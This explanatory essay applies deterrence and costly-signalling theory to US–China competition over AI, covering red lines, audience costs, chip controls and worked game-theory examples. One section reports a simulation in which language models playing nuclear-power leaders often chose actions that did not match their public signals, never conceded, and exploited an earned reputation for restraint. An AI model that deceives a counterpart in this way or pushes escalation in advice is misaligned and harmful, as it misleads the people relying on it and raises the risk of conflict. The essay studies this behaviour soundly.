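# Credible signalling and deterrence between states competing over AI capabilities

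## Deterrence, resolve and the contest over AI

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when American economists and political scientists tried to work out why one government believes another's threat of war. The same question now arises between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. Each has reason to fear that the other will build far more powerful AI first, steal its models, or use a lead to dictate terms, and each would rather prevent this without fighting. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

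The largest fear concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built it. Some people expect the first state to do so to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the military part of that claim holds only if military capability jumps, since rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, and the new system undermines rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. CNAS is more doubtful. Its report deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, and argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes be unworkable.

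Deterrence can matter whichever view is right, because governments act on what they believe. A state that thinks its rival is about to become unbeatable has a motive to interfere, even if that belief is wrong.

### What makes a threat work

The classic account of threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *Arms and Influence* appeared in 1966. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, its opening chapter, separates taking something by force from making someone give it up. Force requires only enough strength. A threat works through the other side's choice, so more has to be in place:

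- The threatening state has to know what its rival values.
- The rival has to understand which act will bring the harm and which will avert it.
- The harm has to depend on what the rival does, so that complying really does spare it.
- The two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed. Complying must cost the rival less than the threatened harm, and the threatener must prefer compliance to inflicting that harm.

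The rival also has to believe the threat, and this is usually the hard part. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. Threats to defend the homeland tend to be credible without anyone stating them. Most other threats have to be made credible because, as Ellsberg (1968) argued in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, carrying out a threat usually hurts the state that made it, so every threat starts out somewhat implausible.

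A state's capability, options and resolve affect whether a rival believes its threats. Capability is what the state can do to its rival if it decides to act. Options are the responses it could use, from minor penalties to war. Resolve is how much loss and risk it would accept rather than give way.

Resolve is the hardest of these to judge. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer described it as the ability to stand firm while others back down, and stressed that nobody can observe it directly. Outsiders have to infer it, partly from the situation (the harm a state would suffer from fighting, or from backing down, including damage to its reputation) and partly from the disposition of the people deciding. Theorists use the word "type" for facts like this about a state that its rival cannot see.

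Having more ways to respond can strengthen or weaken a state's deterrence. A state that can respond only with war may not respond at all to a small offence, so intermediate options help. But Schelling argued that some options hurt the defender, because a rival can see them too and may expect the defender to take the easy way out. He thought deterrence usually fails because someone spots a way out that the defender left itself.

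A red line is an act that a state threatens to punish. Altman and Miller note that a government trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could draw the line at enriching uranium, constructing a weapon or testing one. Every red line needs an assurance, which is a believable promise that a rival who complies will not be punished anyway. In Schelling's example, the threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will save him.

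Schelling also coined the word compellence, for using a threat to make a rival stop or undo something it is already doing. A state that deters can make its threat and wait, and the rival has to make the first hostile move. A state that compels has to act first and often keep acting until the rival gives in. It needs to set a deadline, or the rival can put off complying forever. It also has to specify how far the rival must go back, a question that doesn't arise when the demand is to stay put. And its promise to demand nothing more is harder to believe, since a rival that gives way once may expect a second demand.

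### Four acts a state may want to deter

In the contest over AI, who threatens whom depends on the act in question.

One such act is a rival's race to superintelligence, in which the state that is behind usually threatens the state that is ahead. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and its allies are uniquely placed to build superintelligence, though China may be able to compete. If they are right, China is more likely to be the one making threats. The roles could reverse, however, and CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The threat could be sanctions, war or sabotage. Sabotage is the threat in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable them. Companies in both countries are already improving their models, so "do not race" means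 in practice "slow down" or "stop". Much of what people call deterrence here is therefore closer to compellence, which has the added difficulties that Schelling described.

Deterring the theft of model weights is a separate problem. A thief who copies the weights, the numbers that training produces, gets most of the benefit of that training. The state with the better models makes the deterrent threat, so at present it is mainly the United States threatening China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how well developers can protect their weights among its open research questions. It is also unclear whether Washington objects to such theft in principle. CNAS advises it to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first.

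A state may also want to deter attacks on its own data centres by threatening to retaliate. The state it threatens is typically the one that has fallen behind, and the leader wants to prevent the same strike that the trailing state threatens as punishment. Threats to retaliate for an attack on home soil should be among the easier ones to believe, but Katzke and Futerman give a reason for doubt. An attacker might limit the strike to cyber operations or conventional weapons, betting that a country anxious to avoid nuclear war would not respond with full force. Their argument assumes that states are rational and that the prize is worth fighting for, so it shows that such an attack could make sense to a government, but not that one is likely.

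Finally, a state that already has an AI lead might use it to coerce others. The states trying to deter it would be those without the lead, and they may be weaker on every measure. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks that states have a better chance of deterring particular uses of AI than of deterring its development. She draws on the record in cyberspace, where great powers have struggled to deter malicious activity in general but have had more success with specific attacks in certain contexts. But deterring the use of AI works only while the weaker side can still hurt the leader. If an AI lead neutralised nuclear weapons, a threat made afterwards would be empty, so a government that expects this has a reason to act while the lead is still being built.

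### A worked example

In an example with made-up numbers, one state, the challenger C, is considering crossing a red line drawn by another, the defender D. If C crosses, it gains g = 60 if D yields and loses c = 40 if D responds. If C does not cross, its payoff is zero. D will respond if it is resolved and yield if it is not. C cannot tell whether D is resolved, but estimates the probability at q = 0.4.

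C's expected gain from crossing is then

(1 − q) × g − q × c = 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = 36 − 16 = 20.

This is better than zero, so C goes ahead, although it sees a two-in-five chance of ending up worse off. More generally, crossing pays whenever (1 − q) × g is larger than q × c, which rearranges to

q < g / (g + c).

With these numbers the threshold is 60/100, or 0.6. D deters C only if C puts the chance of a response above that.

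The threat can fail because of any of the three quantities, most obviously q. D may be entirely willing to act and still fail to deter C, because deterrence depends on C's estimate of that willingness. D can raise that estimate with costly signals, which are convincing because a state without the resolve would not find them worth sending.

The threat may instead fail because c, the threatened loss, is too small. If q stays at 0.4, c has to exceed 90 before C holds back. The loss is measured by how much it matters to C, so a large penalty on something C cares little about will not deter it. This is why Schelling wanted the threatener to know what its rival treasures.

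The last quantity, g, is often the one D controls least. With q and c at their original values, C would stay put if the prize were worth less than about 27. If C is instead racing to superintelligence and values success at 960, the threshold rises to 0.96, and D has to make its response look nearly certain. Lonergan raises this difficulty too, arguing that if everyone agrees that a capability would bring an enormous advantage, there may be no threat that outweighs it.

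The same formula shows why doubtful threats sometimes work very well. With g at 60 and c at 540, the threshold is only 0.1. Schelling's reading of Hungary in 1956, when the West stayed out as Soviet forces put down an uprising, fits this pattern. The Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk. Western governments could decide this without believing that the Soviet Union would win a war, or even that it would suffer less in one.

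Deterrence also depends on assurance, C's confidence that it will be safe if it holds back. The example takes that safety for granted by valuing holding back at zero. Suppose instead that C sees a one-in-four chance that D will inflict the same loss of 40 even if C holds back. Holding back is now worth −10, and crossing pays for any q below 0.7, so D's threat has to be more convincing than before to deter C. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, studied an extreme version of this problem, surprise nuclear attack. He calculated the "critical risk", the probability of an American first strike above which the Soviet Union would attack rather than wait. In his case, a more threatening America could therefore be less safe. He gave the example of a proposal to put vulnerable missiles in Europe. The missiles would slightly increase the damage the Soviets would suffer after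 attacking, but they would add much more to what an American first strike could achieve, and so make the Soviets more willing to strike first.

### Why AI is a hard case

The example assumes that C is a single actor, that both sides can recognise the line, and that C can tell when it has crossed it. All three assumptions are harder to defend when states compete over AI.

Private firms do most AI development. Lonergan points out that a government may need their cooperation to carry out a threat, or may have to deter the firms themselves, and that their interests can differ from those of any state. A company deciding whether to train a larger model thinks about customers and competitors, and the loss that a foreign government threatens may fall mostly on others. Assurances also become less credible, because a government can promise restraint only as far as it can make its own companies comply.

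AI also has both civilian and military uses. Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares it more to electricity than to nuclear weapons, because it is used in almost everything and "military AI" would be hard to separate from much of the civilian economy. Katzke and Futerman disagree about superintelligence. They expect a project to build it to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which states have verified arms agreements in the past. That may be true of a dedicated government programme, but it describes present practice poorly, since companies train their most advanced models largely to sell access to them. Outsiders today can see mostly the scale of the hardware, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and Barnett and Scher warn that even this could change.

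There is also no agreed threshold for AGI or superintelligence. A government can say in advance how it will respond to a nuclear test because a test is a distinct event. Lonergan doubts that a state could define reliable indicators that a rival is near the tipping point to superintelligence, or convey a clear threat about a capability it cannot yet picture. CNAS acknowledges that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, and wants the US government to develop a way to track the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of leading systems. Until both sides accept such a measure, the contest favours what Schelling called salami tactics, in which a rival starts with a step too small to provoke a response and gradually enlarges it. A country whose companies release a somewhat better model every few months is advancing in this way, whether or not it intends to.

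## How a costly signal shows resolve

In the worked example, C crosses D's red line because it puts the chance of a response at 0.4, and D needs that estimate to be above 0.6. The simplest remedy would be for D to announce that it will respond, but whether that helps depends on what D stands to lose. Suppose that a resolved D loses 100 by yielding, an unresolved D loses only 30 by yielding, either loses 50 by fighting, and D loses nothing if C doesn't cross. "Fighting" means carrying out whatever response D has threatened, which could be sanctions or sabotage. If C crosses, a resolved D fights because it would lose 50 instead of 100, while an unresolved D yields because it would lose 30 instead of 50.

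If C believed the announcement, a resolved D would save 50 and an unresolved D would save 30. Neither type loses anything by making it, so both would. C therefore learns nothing from the threat, keeps its estimate at 0.4, and crosses. Game theorists call this pooling, which means that both types act the same way and the rival can't tell them apart.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) argues, however, that explicit threats can convey information, in public or in private, if states adjust their policies to what they think other states intend. Even if making a threat requires no sacrifice, the threatened state might respond by arming itself or looking for allies, and a government that isn't serious has less reason to provoke that. Trager also finds that resolved states sometimes prefer to keep quiet about their resolve, and that war can follow from their silence. In the example,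 though, C decides only whether to cross, so D needs to do something that an unresolved D would not copy.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

One answer dates from the 1950s, when the United States had taken on security commitments around the world and had to convince others that it would fight for them. According to Reiter's (2025) introduction, subtitled *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Schelling proposed that states could make their commitments more believable by tying their own hands. Fearon's (1997) *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* later used a formal model to compare this method with sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating audience costs, which are the penalties they will face at home or abroad if they break a public threat or promise. They sink costs by taking on a cost when they send the signal, whatever happens later, such as the expense of mobilising troops.

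Suppose first that D's signal is a sunk cost, s, and that C believes a D that pays it is resolved and a D that doesn't is unresolved. C will then leave a D that pays alone and cross against one that doesn't. An unresolved D that doesn't pay will yield when C crosses, which costs it 30, so it won't pay more than 30 to signal. A resolved D that doesn't pay will have to fight, which costs it 50, so it will pay anything up to 50 to avoid that. For any s between 30 and 50, only resolved Ds pay, and C's belief is correct.

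This outcome is called separating because C can tell the two types apart by what they do. If the payment were below 30, an unresolved D would also want to make it and C could no longer trust the signal, while if it were above 50, neither type would pay. A resolved D will pay just over 30, since it has no reason to pay more. The signal works because the two types have different amounts to lose. If an unresolved D lost 49 by yielding instead of 30, only payments between 49 and 50 would separate them.

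With an audience cost, D instead publicly pledges to respond and loses a further amount, a, if it then yields. An unresolved D that backs down now loses 30 + a. If a is above 20, that is more than the 50 it would lose by fighting, so even an unresolved D would fight. Both types therefore make the pledge, and C does not cross because it expects either type to respond. D loses nothing, since the audience cost applies only if C crosses and D backs down. The pledge deters C by changing what an unresolved D would do, although C learns nothing about D's type.

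If a is only 10, perhaps because voters care little about the issue, an unresolved D loses 40 by backing down after a pledge. That is still better than fighting, so it will yield if C crosses. Resolved Ds can't be the only ones to pledge, because C would then believe every pledge and an unresolved D could make one and lose nothing. Nor can both types always pledge, because C's estimate would stay at 0.4 and it would cross every time. An unresolved D would then lose 40, when it would have lost only 30 by staying silent. The unresolved D therefore has to bluff some of the time, and C has to cross despite a pledge some of the time, at rates that give neither a reason to change.

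C is willing to go either way only if it puts the chance that a pledging D is resolved at exactly 0.6. If an unresolved D pledges with probability x, that requires

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6x) = 0.6,

so 0.4 = 0.24 + 0.36x, and x = 0.16/0.36 = 4/9.

An unresolved D is willing to go either way only if bluffing and silence cost it the same. Silence gives it away, C crosses, and it loses 30. A bluff costs 40 if C crosses and nothing if C doesn't. If C challenges a pledge with probability y, that requires

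40y = 30, so y = 3/4.

A resolved D always pledges, since it then has to fight only three times in four, for an expected loss of 37.5 rather than the 50 it would lose by staying silent. But there is still a 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3 probability that a resolved D is challenged and war follows. A sunk cost of just over 30 would have prevented all of those wars.

### Why tying hands pays better and risks more war

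Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff, meaning they never create costs and then fail to respond. Bluffing occurs in the example because the audience cost is capped at 10, and an unresolved D would rather accept that cost than fight. Fearon's other main result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

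In the example so far, a large audience cost carries no such risk, because C can always be deterred. Suppose instead that one challenger in five wants the prize so badly that it will cross even if certain that D will fight. D can't tell in advance which kind of challenger it faces.

With sunk costs, an unresolved D that copied the signal would still meet an undeterrable challenger one time in five and yield to it. Its expected loss from copying is therefore s + 0.2 × 30, or s + 6, so a payment of 24 is now enough to make copying no better than silence. A resolved D pays the 24 and fights one time in five, for an expected loss of 24 + 10 = 34. An unresolved D loses 30. The average loss, weighted by 0.4 and 0.6, is 31.6. War happens only when a resolved D meets an undeterrable challenger, with probability 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%.

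With an audience cost above 20, both types pledge, and both have to fight one time in five. Each loses 10 on average, far less than 31.6. But the chance of war rises by 12 percentage points to 20%, because unresolved Ds that would otherwise have given way now fight to avoid the audience cost.

Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, work out when this extra danger arises. If every challenger can be deterred, large audience costs lead to no more war than sunk costs do. The same is true if undeterrable challengers are so common that an unresolved D would rather not commit itself. If seven in ten challengers were undeterrable, for example, an unresolved D would lose an expected 35 by pledging but only 30 by staying silent, so it would stay silent. A pledge would then distinguish a resolved D from an unresolved one, as a sunk cost does. The extra wars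 occur when undeterrable challengers exist but are rare enough that an unresolved D is willing to pledge.

This may describe the contest over AI, because a government that expects lasting dominance from superintelligence may be impossible to deter, while one that expects ordinary commercial gains can probably be deterred. A defender that ties its hands deters the government that expects commercial gains, but also commits itself to fighting the one that expects dominance.

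Fearon's ranking also depends on treating the two signals as separate. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that military moves send both at once. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, and it also makes D more willing to fight, because D becomes more likely to win. When a single move has both effects, bluffing is possible even without a limit on audience costs. This bears on Fearon's own puzzle of why real leaders bluff when his model implies that they shouldn't. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a Purdue dissertation, challenges the ranking more directly. It treats mobilisation as a hedge against deterrence failing, and finds that mobilising can be better than tying hands, especially when the state is pessimistic about deterrence or averse to risk.

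### Installment and reducible costs

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that sunk costs and tied hands are only two of four ways a signal can be costly. The sender can incur the cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on what the sender does afterwards. The table illustrates the four combinations with hypothetical examples for a state that wants to deter attacks on its data centres.

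| Kind of cost | When D pays | Does the cost depend on what D does later? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | D takes a large data centre off commercial work for a week to rehearse its response in public |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: D pays only if it backs down | D's president promises on television to retaliate |
| Installment | Later | No | D commits itself to keeping air-defence crews at its main data centres for ten years |
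| Reducible | Now | Yes: D recovers some of the cost by carrying out its threat | D buys backup servers and spare transformers, which would limit its losses in a conflict |

Most real signals combine several of these. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, which has a sunk cost to build and an installment cost to run. By Quek's rough estimate, maintaining the weapons at one NATO base costs about $260 million a year, compared with $384 million in total for building the special infrastructure at existing airbases.

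The weakness of an installment cost is that D might stop paying. In the original example, where C can always be deterred, a signal has to cost an unresolved D at least 30 to be convincing. If an unresolved D could quietly cancel the programme after paying two-thirds of the bill, the promised total would have to be 45, which is still below the 50 that a resolved D would be willing to pay. If an unresolved D could cancel after paying half, the total would have to be 60, and the signal would fail because a resolved D would not pay that much. Quek notes that a state may need to tie its hands to make its installments believable.

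Reducible costs have the opposite effect because they lower the cost of carrying out the threat. Suppose D can pay part of the cost of fighting in advance. If it prepays a little over 20 of the 50, fighting will then cost it less than 30, and even an unresolved D would rather fight than yield, so C stays put whatever it believes about D's type. Either type would make this prepayment of about 20, which is less than the sunk cost of 30, though using a large audience cost would cost D even less.

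A state can also reduce the cost of fighting by protecting its people. Quek uses this to explain why some fairly low-cost gestures seem to have worked in the Cold War. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantanamo. Days later, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. This report was among the key intelligence Khrushchev received just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Both measures would have made a war less costly for the United States without making an American victory more likely. Khrushchev also learned that American forces had gone to a higher state of alert, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of these signals.

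All of this assumes that D's type stays the same after it sends the signal. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply Quek's four kinds of cost to AI and warn that leaders and their aims can change, especially if AI greatly increases their power.

### Choosing a signal before knowing one's own resolve

A sunk cost has to be expensive because an unresolved D can choose to copy it. Sawada and colleagues ask what happens if D gives up that choice. In their proposal, D commits to a signalling rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule sets which signal D will send if it turns out to be resolved and which it will send if it does not. D remains free to fight or yield when the dispute arises.

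Under such a rule, C only has to be able to tell the signals apart. If D has bound itself to spend 1 when it is resolved and nothing when it isn't, an unresolved D cannot spend the 1, so C can rely on a signal that would have been worthless without the rule. With one challenger in five undeterrable, a resolved D now loses 1 + 10 = 11 and an unresolved D loses 30, for an average of 22.4.

| What D does | D's average loss | Chance of war |
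|---|---|---|
| Sends no signal | 38 | 40% |
| Makes a pledge with an audience cost of 10 | 33 | 30% |
| Pays a sunk cost of 24 | 31.6 | 8% |
| Follows a rule fixed in advance, with a signal that costs 1 | 22.4 | 8% |
| Makes a pledge with an audience cost above 20 | 10 | 20% |

These numbers follow the pattern that Sawada and colleagues prove more generally. Large audience costs remain the best choice for D, though not for peace. If D can create only small ones, the rule is better for both D and peace. They also find that being able to create somewhat larger audience costs can leave D worse off. When those costs are so small that both types always pledge, raising them doesn't discourage bluffing and only increases what D loses when a challenger calls its bluff.

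The meaning of the signal can also reverse, which is their oddest result. Suppose D has a 0.55 chance of being resolved. If D spends 1 only when it is resolved, its expected cost is 0.55. If it spends 1 only when it is unresolved, its expected cost falls to 0.45, and C learns just as much. Spending money would then be a sign of weakness and doing nothing a sign of strength. In their model this happens whenever D is more likely to be resolved than not, because the expected cost is lowest when the rarer type sends the costly signal.

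The theorem assumes that D is uncertain about how much C wants the prize, in a way that makes revealing everything the best policy. In the simplified example, D could do better still with a rule under which its unresolved type sometimes sends the resolved signal.

The larger difficulty is ensuring that a state follows its rule. Sawada and colleagues suggest using laws and automated algorithms. They point to existing schemes such as DEFCON, the American system of alert levels, which links levels of threat to costly measures that rivals can observe. During the Cuban missile crisis, the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues that the Soviet Union would notice any reduction in alert and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. But officials could still choose the alert level, so DEFCON shows only part of what the proposal needs. A government that finds itself unresolved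 has a strong incentive to break the rule and send the stronger signal. Under a reversed rule, the law would require it to spend money advertising its own weakness. Sawada and colleagues leave to future research the case where a state can override its rule.

### How people and governments respond to costly signals

Quek tested his four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The text gave X's signal a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

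| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High-cost sunk-cost and tied-hands signals made the threat more credible, but low-cost versions were no more credible than a costless threat. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may suggest a lack of resolve. Installment costs had a weaker effect, and the difference between the costless and high-cost versions was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs increased credibility at both the low and high levels. Comparing rows would be a mistake, though, because the costless threats should all have been equally credible, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording clearly affected the ratings. The participants were also judging an imaginary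 dispute in which they had nothing at stake.

Quek's earlier experiments, from 2016, did give participants something at stake, and they supported the theory less. Participants assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but recipients were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it. Costless threats also worked better than the theory allows, deterring 51% of recipients online and 56% in a laboratory at MIT. However, Quek cites survey experiments by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer (2018) in which both sunk costs and tied hands made threats more credible. A sample of elites in those experiments responded much as the public did, which is some evidence that the results apply to people who make such decisions.

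Tying hands works only if the rival understands the signal and some audience would punish the leader hard enough for backing down. Sawada and colleagues list several studies whose results are consistent with such audience costs, starting with experiments by Tomz (2007). They find weaker evidence that these costs are usually large enough to commit a leader, and cite sceptics such as Snyder and Borghard (2011) and Katagiri and Min (2019). For a meta-analysis, they refer readers to Tang, who in July 2026 published a synthesis of case studies based on Bayesian logic, which updates beliefs as evidence comes in.

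The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and, as Quek reports, found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Historical cases are an awkward way to test the theory, because if it is right, a leader who faces a large audience cost will seldom back down and incur it. Even so, Trachtenberg was looking for any important role for audience costs, and he struggled to find a case where they had much effect.

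The effect of a public pledge depends heavily on the size of its audience cost. In the table of D's choices above, the pledge with an audience cost of 10 is worse for D than a sunk cost and makes war almost four times as likely. If the sceptics are right, many public pledges have audience costs this small.

It is also unclear how far the answer depends on the political system. Slantchev describes the common view that democratic leaders are better at signalling because open political competition exposes them to punishment. On that view, an American pledge about AI should carry more weight than a Chinese one. But Quek cites more recent research suggesting that audience costs also exist in authoritarian states, so Washington would be unwise to assume that Beijing could break a public commitment with little political damage.

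### Automated threats and simulated crises

A state can also tie its hands by taking the decision to respond away from its leaders. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) used survey experiments to study nuclear threats backed by automated systems. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the experiments show that automation may make such threats more credible because it reduces human control. Sawada and colleagues also read the work as evidence that people see automated systems as a commitment device.

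In the example, an automated response has the same effect as an audience cost above 20. An unresolved D can no longer yield, so C has to expect a fight. It also has the same drawback, which is that D will fight an undeterrable challenger over something it would have preferred to give up. In addition, a faulty sensor might start a war that neither side chose. The algorithms that Sawada and colleagues propose are safer in this respect because they would automate the signal but leave the decision to fight to people.

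Payne studied what happens when AI models make both decisions. Three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne could compare every signal with the action that followed it, which historians can rarely do.

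The models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time. Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back off. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath Payne could observe, and after only 18% of actual uses of tactical nuclear weapons. In the few cases where deterrence worked, the threatening model had already shown that it would follow through. No model ever chose any of the eight options involving a concession. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

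A reputation formed under one set of conditions can badly mislead opponents under another, as happened with GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six out of eight, sometimes against opponents that still expected restraint.

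The 25% is not an estimate of how often governments back down. Measuring how well nuclear threats worked even within the simulation would require comparing that figure with how often opponents de-escalated without such a threat. Most of the threats also came in the middle of a crisis, often to make the opponent retreat. This is compellence, which Schelling expected to be harder than deterrence. Real leaders also make concessions, as Khrushchev did when he offered a settlement in 1962, but none of the models made that kind of move in 329 turns.

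The models may be a poor stand-in for governments for other reasons too. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in his own games had no citizens to protect, and the instructions gave some of them a risk-tolerant leadership style. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the story, because the deadlines were part of particular scenarios. A model whose reasoning about commitment resembles Schelling's may also just be repeating what people have written about him.

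The simulation is better evidence about the models than about states. That matters if governments consult such systems in a crisis, and Payne says defence ministries are already exploring how AI could support their decisions. A model whose advice never includes a concession could make a government look more resolved than its leaders are. The games are most useful for studying states as a source of hypotheses, such as that a deadline makes past restraint a poor guide to future behaviour. To test that, researchers would have to give human officials the same scenarios, with and without the deadline.

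## Chip controls, spending and pledges as signals

Governments were sending signals about AI before anyone ran simulations of them. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, was an early attempt to sort these signals. It reviews the academic literature on signalling and then looks at three cases: military AI, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and private companies' releases of large language models.

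It uses the same four kinds of cost as Quek. For example, a public promise to test AI models ties a government's hands, while building the testing facilities is a sunk cost. Tools that track how data centres use their chips are an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models is a reducible cost.

Chip controls, spending and pledges are mostly ways to show good intentions. To deter, a state has to show that it would carry out a threat, and the brief's definition of a costly signal is too loose for that purpose. It covers any statement or action for which the sender will be penalised if it backs down. This includes tied hands but not sunk costs, and it leaves out whether a state that lacked resolve would have accepted the same penalty.

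In the third case, Anthropic, an American AI developer, held back its Claude model until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the brief treats the delay as a costly signal of restraint. But the decision was a company's and revealed little about what the US government would do. CSET cautions that firms may think about costs differently from governments, that their interests may conflict with those of their home state, and that some signals are unintentional. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that signals can be powerful when government and industry send them together.

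The US government and American AI companies have often sent conflicting signals on chips. While Washington restricted sales to China, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, produced the H20 chip to fit within the limits. Anthropic lobbied to keep the limits strict. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended the Trump–Xi summits in Beijing and Washington in 2026 (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A Chinese official trying to judge how far the US government would go has to decide which of these signals to take into account.

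### What the chip controls cost, and who paid

| Date | American decision | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them | Chip and tool makers, which lost Chinese sales |
| October 2023 | Changed the performance thresholds so that more chips needed a licence | Mainly Nvidia, which had designed chips to fit the old limits |
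| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale | Nvidia, which took a charge of about $4.5 billion |
| July–August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 after all, in return for 15% of the revenue | Nvidia, though it regained access to the market |
| December 2025 | Announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with 25% going to the government | Nvidia, on the same terms |
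| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres | Chip sellers and foreign data-centre operators |

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay by a critic of the controls, puts the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. It gives no breakdown, and other estimates might be lower, but the losses were clearly large. They fell mostly on companies and their shareholders. A government that cares only moderately about Chinese AI can accept such losses more easily than losses to its own budget.

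The controls did cause the government political trouble. They annoyed Japan and the Netherlands, which the essay describes as unwilling participants, and companies that lose sales lobby against them. Presidents from both parties kept the main controls in place anyway, which is hard to explain unless Washington was willing to give up a good deal of trade to slow China's progress in AI.

A government can be willing to forgo chip sales but unwilling to risk a war, so the chip controls don't show that Washington would sabotage a Chinese data centre. A rival learns most about the options close to the one it has seen used. The early controls also limited China's capability without making a deterrent threat. The 2022 rules listed nothing that China could stop doing to get the chips back, so they gave it no reason to hold back from any particular act.

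The Chinese government publicly treats the controls as evidence of hostility. On 1 December 2026, its commerce ministry called American rules on overseas computing power and advanced semiconductors an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Ministries make such statements partly for effect, so this one is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe.

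On the same day, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that Washington sought either strangulation or regime change, as quoted in the Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But a government that did want to strangle China would have said the same thing, because saying it required no sacrifice. Beijing also had four years of chip controls to weigh against Colby's assurance.

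### Trading a control away

American officials stopped the H20 chip in April 2025 because running a trained model, like training one, takes powerful chips. The Cairo Review essay says the government saw the H20 as the last hardware chokepoint. About three months later, the government reversed the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the H20 as a negotiating chip.

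The effect on later threats depends on what Beijing thought the control was for. In the worked example, C puts the chance that D is resolved at 0.4, and D needs that estimate to be above 0.6. Suppose C thinks that a resolved D would trade away a control of this kind with probability 0.2, and that an unresolved D would do so with probability 0.7. When D trades it away, C's estimate falls to

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16.

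D is now much further from deterring C than it was before it imposed the control.

Defenders of the policy can reply that export controls are bargaining tools and that nobody should have taken them for commitments. If C had always expected either type to sell at the right price, the two probabilities would be equal and C's estimate would stay at 0.4. D would then gain some rare earths from the trade without losing credibility.

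Schelling's point about assurance also supports this side. If the United States wants something from China in return for relaxing its controls, it has to be able to relax them, and lifting them when China complies should make the next American offer more believable.

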